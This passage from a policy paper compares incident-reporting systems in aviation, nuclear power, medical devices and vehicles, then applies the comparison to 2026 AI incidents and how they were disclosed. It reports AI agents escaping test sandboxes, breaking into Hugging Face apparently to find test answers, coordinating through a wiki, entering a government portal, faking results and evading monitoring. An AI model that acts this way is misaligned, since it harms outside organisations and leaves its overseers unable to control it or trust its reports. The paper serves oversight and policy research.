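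This secrecy did the public less harm than it might have because the commission runs its own reporting system. Plants must notify it of serious events within hours, and it normally publishes the notices, with the plant's name, soon afterwards. For many events, the plant must also submit a written report within 60 days that covers the cause and any human errors. These reports are public too. The United States has had this public system alongside the confidential exchange for decades.

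These written reports fell from a couple of thousand a year in the mid-1980s to a few hundred. Plants became more reliable, but the commission also narrowed its reporting rules, so the decline alone is not a measure of safety. INPO's effect also cannot be separated from the commission's.

The nuclear precedent only partly fits AI. When INPO began, most American nuclear plants belonged to regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost little by helping one in Pennsylvania. The utilities also expected an accident at any plant to damage them all. AI developers may share that concern, but they compete for the same customers.

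### Compulsory reports without names in Europe

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes reporting compulsory but protects the people who report. Pilots, engineers, controllers and other aviation staff must report listed safety events, usually to their employer, within 72 hours. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Authorities may not record personal details in their databases, and generally cannot prosecute someone for an unintentional breach they learned of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or very serious negligence.

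The reports go into a central European database. Airlines, manufacturers and other listed parties can request information from it, while the public gets annual reviews with anonymised data. The Dutch broadcaster RTL asked for information connected with Flight MH17, the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014. In 2024 the EU's highest court held that neither the public nor the media had a right to information from the reports in any form, so a rule written to protect pilots and engineers also covered what governments may have known about a dangerous airspace.

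The database held 953,633 reports at the end of 2014, according to the *Annual Safety Review 2014* from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA). The new rules applied from November 2015. Five years after the law entered into force, the European Commission (2020) concluded that companies were submitting more reports and that the reports were more complete. This is one of the few before-and-after assessments of a reporting law, but the Commission had proposed the law itself. The law also changed the list of reportable events, the deadlines and the protection of staff at the same time, so the rise cannot be credited to confidentiality alone.

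### Device failures outside the public database

American manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a searchable database. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead, so that its reviewers would not have to read thousands of similar reports. It did not put these "alternative summary reports" in the public database.

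In 2019 Kaiser Health News, a non-profit news service, reported that the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while nearly 10,000 more malfunctions appeared only in the hidden summaries. A surgeon who checked the public database would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released more than five million reports going back two decades. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal use into a stricter regulatory category.

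Secrecy did not make manufacturers more candid in this case, because they already had to report. The FDA gained only less paperwork, which it could have had without secrecy. Its current programme for summary reports puts them in the public database. The FDA also already had the stapler data, so the case weakens any claim that an agency can be trusted to act alone on the reports it receives.

### Crash narratives under a company's claim of secrecy

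Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver-assistance systems. Companies originally had to file the first report within a day of learning of a serious crash, but NHTSA extended this to five days in 2025. NHTSA publishes the data, but a company can claim that three items are confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash.

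Tesla claimed confidentiality for its crash narratives for years, so the public data showed that a crash had happened but little about why. Tesla told a court in 2025, when *The Washington Post* was seeking its data, that rivals could use the information to assess its technology. That may be true, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and also has rivals, let NHTSA publish its narratives under the same rule.

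A claim of this kind gives the company something close to a veto over releasing the most useful part of the report, because the narrative stays hidden until NHTSA examines and rejects the claim. A qualified disclosure agreement for AI could set a deadline for the agency to accept or reject each marking, after which the text could be released.

Publishing incident narratives does not ensure that they are honest. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million, and the company paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report. Video from the car contradicted Cruise's account, and an AI agent's activity logs could similarly contradict a developer's account.

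### Reporting that survived publicity

Making a database public need not reduce reporting. Pilots, airports and airlines voluntarily tell the FAA when aircraft hit birds. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River. Two months later, the FAA proposed keeping its bird-strike records secret because it feared that publicity would discourage reports. The transportation secretary rejected the proposal, and the FAA made the database public that April. The FAA recorded about a quarter more strikes in 2009 than in 2008. A later study, cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of wildlife collisions involving commercial aircraft.

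The Hudson landing itself probably encouraged people to report bird strikes. A bird strike is also rarely the pilot's fault, so publicity does the reporter little harm. In the incentive model, a developer needs no veto when the loss from release is this small. Some AI incidents may be similar, such as those caused by a flaw in software that many companies bought from the same supplier.

Wei and Heim describe research finding that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average in states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had taken the key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints fell by about 13%. This evidence is unusually good because it measures harm rather than the number of reports.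 It supports compulsory reporting more directly than it supports publicity, since the laws did several things at once.

### What the comparison can support

The table sets out the main systems.

| System | Who receives reports | What stays secret | What the public sees | Number and quality of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA, not the regulator | Reporter's identity | Selected reports without names | About a tenfold rise after the move to NASA; frank about human error |
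| Railway version of ASRS | NASA | Reporter's identity | Lessons without names | Only 23 of about 800 companies joined |
| Airline programmes | Airline, union and FAA | Reports held by the FAA | Little | Steady use, but trends are hard to interpret |
| Patient safety organisations | Private bodies | Reports and analysis | National statistics | 59% of general hospitals took part by 2019 |
| INPO | The industry's own institute | Reports, including copies given to the regulator | Almost nothing | No public count |
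| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Regulator | Security and some commercial details | Named reports with causes | Fell over decades as plants and rules changed |
| EU aviation rules | Employers, then national authorities | Names and individual reports | Anonymised annual reviews | More reports, and more complete |
| FDA summary reports | Regulator | Whole summaries, until 2019 | Nothing in the database, until 2019 | Millions of reports that outsiders could not easily use |
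| US automated-vehicle order | Regulator | Narratives, if the company claims secrecy | Basic crash data | Some narratives hidden; Cruise left out a key fact |

Wei and Heim studied nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Reporting systems meant for learning tend to be voluntary and to protect the reporter. Regulators usually run the systems that companies must report to, and in most of these the agency, at least, knows which company reported. Wei and Heim found little research on whether companies, as opposed to individuals, need anonymity.

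The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and by default sends each to the agencies responsible. Doctors, laboratories, poison centres and state agencies all report harm from pesticides, so no manufacturer could keep an incident quiet by withholding its own report. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compare 11 systems, most of which give the public some direct access to data. They warn that voluntary systems may miss many events even when reporters have legal protection.

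None of this evidence compares a consent right with a consultation right. The systems differ in who reports, whether the law requires it, what the penalties are and how easily someone else could discover the event. Most have no reliable count of unreported incidents. Even in the best cases, such as the move to NASA, several things changed at once, so an AI agency could copy ASRS's confidentiality and still get the railway result.

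Aviation also has outside observers that AI lacks. A reader replying to the CircleID commentary on AI reporting points out that air traffic controllers can see a pilot's mistake on radar without a report. A pilot who files with ASRS does so partly for protection from penalties for a violation that the FAA may already know about. Nobody outside an AI company can watch its tests this way, so a developer has less to gain from a promise of protection.

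### Why removing names hides little in AI

Anonymizing a report protects a pilot who reports to NASA better than it would protect an AI developer, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of leading developers. With five developers, a reader guessing at random would be right a fifth of the time. A victim of the incident can do better by comparing the date in the report with its own server logs.

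Technical detail makes it harder to keep a developer anonymous. *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists what a full description of an AI agent may include, such as its permissions, memory, software versions and connected tools. Together these could identify a developer as reliably as its name, but other developers may need them to find the same fault. Experts consulted for the paper also worried about attacks on the reporting system itself. A central store of these descriptions would be an attractive target.

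In the 1970s, the aviation industry demanded that NASA leave airline names and aircraft makes and models out of its incident reports. NASA now runs database searches on particular models, including one on faults in the Boeing 737. It can name the model without revealing the airline, because many airlines fly the 737. But an AI developer usually builds its own model, so naming the model would identify the company.

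A report is easiest to anonymize when the fault lies in something many companies share. NASA can report a confusing runway sign without saying which pilot misread it. Similarly, CAISSI could warn every developer that uses the same browsing tool as Alder without naming Alder. If the fault were in Alder's own model, naming the model would identify Alder.

Confidential reports from individual employees might work better, since the leading developers employ thousands of people. NASA's methods could keep an employee's name from the public and the government, but the employer would often guess who had written about a particular test. Airline unions help run their members' reporting programmes and can defend those members. Wei and Heim note that unions barely exist in the AI industry, so a law against retaliation would have to provide more of the protection.

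## What happened when AI developers reported incidents in 2026

Aviation and nuclear regulators wrote their confidentiality rules after learning from accidents what reports would contain. AI regulators had their first comparable experience in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers during tests. No published agreement specified who could see the resulting reports, so companies, victims and officials largely improvised.

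An agreement about onward disclosure affects only the last part of the delay, after the developer has noticed the incident and told a government. Hoefer finds "at least three different clocks" in the case of the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police. The table gives the dates for that case and the other main ones, all in 2026 unless stated.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When a government heard | When the public heard |
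|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July | The European Commission, before OpenAI's announcement | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Unclear | The European Commission, on an undisclosed date | By 9 September, from outside researchers |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
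| Claude models break into three organisations | Before 30 July | Apparently late July | The European Commission, before Anthropic's announcement | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Claude model files visa applications | May and August; accounts differ on the year | Unclear | October | October, from Anthropic |
| Claude model sends a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October, from Anthropic |
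| Gemini breaks into three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | After nearly two months, when a newspaper asked |

No regulator was the first to publish any of these incidents.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a hard test of its agents' hacking ability in an environment with no internet access. The agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal alert on 19 July led to the agents' activity being found by staff, who connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July.

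No agreement between OpenAI and a government could have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face was free to describe what happened to its own systems. At most, OpenAI could have hidden that the agents were its own.

A nondisclosure agreement might have mattered more in late May, when an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A testing centre that received a report then could have asked other developers whether their agents were doing the same. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. They blocked the faults they knew about, and testing resumed. A promise of secrecy can persuade a company to report something it would rather hide, but only if the warning reaches someone who would make the report.

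OpenAI was quicker to report a software flaw. By 8 July, three days after opening the security incident, it had told JFrog, the maker of the software its agents had exploited, about one of the weaknesses. Software companies have long-standing customs for reporting flaws to one another, but no similar custom existed for telling a government that an agent had escaped.

OpenAI (2026) called its findings of 21 July preliminary and added dated updates to the same page. A week later it disclosed that its agents had also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services. It did not name the services but said it would notify their owners directly. In late August, outside investigators found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, although earlier accounts had suggested one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking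 incident*, 2026).

In July, Arnold and Llerena asked whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before and whether its monitoring had worked. OpenAI answered both questions in its August report. It described the signs in May and admitted that it had not run its best monitoring system on these tests, although that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The public had a rough account within two days of the alert and a reasonably full one after five weeks. OpenAI published an incomplete account, said it was incomplete and corrected it in public, which weakens the argument that companies need secrecy because their first accounts are often wrong. An agency could handle an early summary the same way.

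OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe spending a total of six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report explicitly says so.

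That statement would be a useful addition to a qualified disclosure agreement. It lets the developer remove sensitive passages while someone who has read the original tells readers whether the missing parts matter. But it only covers what the investigators saw. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack. The investigation therefore didn't cover the signs that staff missed in May. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole two months, but in less depth than METR's 91 pages.

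### The European Commission asks for more

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the European Commission about their break-ins before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI can have given the Commission only about a day's warning, since it made the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July.

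The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety and security. The Commission did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German article based on the Euronews report, the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It wanted to know about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitored their models.

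The Commission's requests for information are a step before formal proceedings, though Fischer and Presta describe them as the opening of an investigation. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and had their replies by 24 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how each developer had changed its risk assessments. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

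It may be hard to show that the companies had a duty to report. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and four members of the European Parliament say that this leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Act applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. If the companies read the Act more narrowly, they could argue that they had no such duty and that anything they told the Commission in July was voluntary.

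The European case is modest evidence that confidentiality alone does not produce a full report. The European Commission has to protect companies' trade secrets, and OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their incidents early, but it still wanted much more information. It obtained replies by using a power backed by fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The Commission has not released those replies, so outsiders can't tell whether they were franker than the companies' initial reports. Regnier said that the rules had already made AI companies hand over information but declined to give details.

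The Commission's secrecy is also incomplete. Bloomberg learned about the planned proceedings from people who asked for anonymity because the information was confidential. Companies therefore face some risk of leaks, and the public still learns little about what they told the regulator.

The German wiki incident shows how little outsiders can find out about a confidential report. For seven weeks, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used the wiki, a site for software developers, as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). OpenAI had chosen not to publicise the episode. In September the Commission confirmed that the company had sent it an incident report, but Regnier did not say when.

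If the Commission received the report before the researchers published their findings, it knew about the episode and kept quiet. Otherwise, it may have learned of the episode online, like the public. An agency could make this timing clear by publishing the dates on which it receives reports, without names or details. Even a nondisclosure agreement could allow that, although journalists would probably try to match the dates to companies.

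### Australia's public mailbox

In Australia the government was both the victim of the incident and the recipient of the report. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines accessed non-public parts of a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but no personal records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, but the other accounts give June.

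OpenAI found the breach in August. It emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, and said it had spent the time since "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia told the country's cyber security centre on 15 September. The responsible minister heard about the breach that week, and the prime minister's office heard at the weekend. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese announced the breach two days later, after a phone call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

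The government received a report after 84 days, and the public heard 14 days later. Even in those 14 days, officials were mainly passing the email upwards and working out what it meant, not disputing secrecy. A named contact who understood the message would have saved more time than any confidentiality clause.

The State Department could look for the visa applications in its own records, but Australian agencies had not noticed the breach. Nearly everything Albanese announced came from OpenAI's email. If a strict nondisclosure agreement had covered that email and required OpenAI's consent for disclosure, OpenAI might have been able to stop the prime minister from telling the public about a break-in at a government website. Few governments would sign such an agreement with this case in mind. A right to be consulted would have barely constrained Australia, because Albanese spoke to Altman before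 the announcement anyway.

The choice between nondisclosure and qualified disclosure would have mattered more if OpenAI had first reported the breach to CAISSI, the American testing centre, as soon as it found it. Under nondisclosure, CAISSI would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell Australia. Under qualified disclosure, it could have followed the procedure in the Alder example, which takes eleven days. Fischer and Presta say OpenAI waited a month, so Australia could have heard nearly three weeks sooner, probably through an official who knew whom to call.

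OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. It had shared preliminary findings about the Hugging Face attack in July, but Hugging Face had already disclosed that attack publicly, while nobody in Australia knew about the portal breach. The incentive model predicts this pattern, because a company has more reason to report an incident that is likely to become public anyway. The explanation could also be innocent, because the Hugging Face attack was much larger and more urgent, and OpenAI found the Australian breach while sorting through a huge volume of old records.

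In response to the report, Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI had committed a crime. Other developers will have noticed this. A promise not to publish would not have protected OpenAI from the inquiry, but a safe harbour could have.

The inquiry will also ask why Australia's security agencies failed to detect the breach. If the report had stayed secret, officials could have kept that failure quiet too.

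### Anthropic's disclosures

According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models should not have had internet access, but an error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left the connection open. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. The Hugging Face attack apparently prompted the review, so Anthropic seems to have looked for the incidents, told the Commission and published within about two weeks.

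OpenAI's announcement gave every other developer a reason to check its own records, and at least one found something. The incentive model leaves out this benefit of publicity. If OpenAI had reported the attack under a nondisclosure agreement and Hugging Face had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have looked until much later. Under qualified disclosure, an agency could have sent the other developers a private warning. That would probably have prompted Anthropic to check too, but it would not have reached Irregular or other testing companies unless the agency thought to include them.

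News of the false police tip was public by 9 October, two days after the police heard, so an agreement would have done little to speed it up. The Philadelphia police complained about the delay in detecting and reporting the tip, and most of that delay came before Anthropic noticed it.

Qualified disclosure could have helped other organisations that accept forms from the public, such as police forces and visa offices around the world, since any developer's test agents could make the same mistake on their websites. An agency that received Anthropic's report could have told them what the unwanted submissions looked like without naming Anthropic or Philadelphia. Under nondisclosure, the agency would have needed Anthropic's consent, which Anthropic would probably have given because it was about to publish the story itself.

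Anthropic was criticised even though it reported voluntarily, and much of the criticism was that it reported late. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should report sooner, but it could also conclude that it shouldn't report incidents it discovers late. A safe harbour for old incidents might be the best way to prevent that.

### Gemini and the newspaper

Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. It is unclear whether Google had told any government before then.

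An agreement that required a public summary after 60 days would have produced one at about the same time, without depending on a reporter to find the story. Nondisclosure would have changed little, because a government and Google would both have said nothing and the newspaper would still have called.

The outside laboratory may have been in a better position to report than either of them. But a tester's contract with the developer can forbid it to talk to officials, and a government that negotiates only with the developer can miss this. The government could ask for a clause that lets outside testers report incidents directly to the agency, on the same terms as the developer. Irregular's error in the Claude tests is another reason for such a clause, since an outside tester may have caused the incident and would then know things that the developer doesn't.

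### What governments and companies asked for

Singapore made the broadest request in October, calling for immediate transparency. According to The Straits Times, K. Shanmugam said other countries had asked the main AI companies for the same, so that governments could understand events as they happened. OpenAI replied with its promise to alert organisations once it is confident of an incident. Chris Lehane was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a deadline.

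OpenAI could have followed its rule in Australia and still taken a month to report, if it needed that long to become confident. Under Singapore's request, the reporting period would begin much earlier. The request covers only when the government is told, not whom the government may tell afterwards.

A government that wants raw information within hours has a stronger reason to promise secrecy, at least briefly, because much of what it receives will be wrong. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a simple notice first and a fuller report after dealing with the incident. The notice could stay confidential for a few days while the company checks its facts, and the full report could be subject to conditions for release. Confidentiality would need an exception from the start for warning people in danger.

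OpenAI and the Australian government are working on recommendations for formal reporting protocols but don't appear to have published a draft. The events of September suggest that a protocol should include a contact who is on duty, a deadline that runs from discovery, and a rule on whether the affected agency or the company makes the announcement.

In mid-September, OpenAI also introduced its own framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to KBIA. ITPro reports that OpenAI revealed six more instances of misbehaviour at about the same time. The framework addresses the lack of clear criteria that OpenAI blamed for its silence about the German wiki. But OpenAI wrote the criteria and decides which incidents meet them, so it keeps much of the control that a consent right would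 give it.

Beyond incident reports, METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators with that access would see a developer's most valuable secrets, so they would need to keep the raw material strictly confidential and agree in advance which conclusions they could publish.

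According to the Associated Press, the American government's CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, including its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Nothing suggests that a developer's veto caused this. An agreement that says an agency "may" publish a summary would not help if the agency doesn't want to, so the agreement would have to say that it "must".

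Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, thought the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but said he couldn't be sure "because reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary".

### Victims who want a say

Some of the pressure for secrecy comes from the victims. OpenAI and Anthropic have let affected organisations stay unnamed, in effect requiring their consent before naming them.

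Victims have understandable reasons to avoid publicity. Claude got into the three organisations partly by guessing weak passwords and using poorly protected services, and few companies want to reveal such weaknesses. Publicity could also attract other attackers before the victim has fixed the problem.

However, a victim's silence can harm its own customers. If an agent enters a hospital's supplier, the hospital would want to know, but the supplier may be as reluctant as any developer to tell it. In IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, said that customer safety should decide whom a company tells and when, which may mean contacting the software's users before announcing the problem. All 50 states already override the victim's preference when a breach exposes certain kinds of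 personal information, as CNA explained in September, by requiring companies to notify people.

An agreement could let a victim keep its name out of public summaries without giving it control over the lessons drawn from the incident. OpenAI's general accounts of its past incidents already work roughly this way. The agency would also need to be free to warn the victim's customers if they were in danger. Government victims, such as Australia, which named itself, probably need a separate rule, because a public body owes its citizens an explanation that a private company may not owe.

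Leaving victims unnamed makes a developer's account harder to check. Hugging Face could confirm or dispute OpenAI's account because it was publicly known to be the victim. Outsiders can't ask the owners of the four unnamed services whether OpenAI described their cases accurately, or when it told them. An agency that knew the names could ask, which is a good reason to require developers to identify victims to the receiving agency even when they leave them out of the public report.

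### Counting the public cases

By 30 October, the AI security company Manifold Security had listed 59 publicly reported incidents in which an AI agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend. All of them took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, IT Brew reports. Companies fully explained the root cause in 24% of the incidents (about 14) and gave the exact model and version in 12% (about seven).

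The Australian portal took 98 days, longer than the median. The figure for the Hugging Face attack depends heavily on the starting date. OpenAI announced its involvement 11 days after its agents began using stolen Hugging Face credentials, but 70 days after 12 May, when an agent left the first unauthorised message inside OpenAI.

The true median is probably longer. An incident from September 2026 could appear in the ledger only if someone disclosed it by the end of October, so the ledger includes only those recent cases that were disclosed quickly. It also omits incidents that nobody has disclosed. Manifold sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in showing that companies disclose too little, although the ledger's low figures for root causes fit what happened in July.

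A separate study searched the securities filings of 21 listed American companies for 307 AI incidents at those companies and could identify only seven, about 2%. The companies did not necessarily hide the other 300. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but most AI incidents may be too small to qualify or may not involve security at all. The result shows that securities disclosure rules are a poor substitute for an incident-reporting system.

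Both counts start from incidents that were already public, so they omit any incident that a nondisclosure agreement kept secret. They therefore can't show how many confidential reports governments hold, what those reports contain, or whether promising secrecy brings in more of them.

METR has come closer to seeing the hidden cases. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of non-public information. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and faked results. METR and Manifold define incidents differently, so subtracting one count from the other would be meaningless. But four competitors were willing to let an outsider study their private records and publish a total. The Hugging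 Face attack became public two months later.
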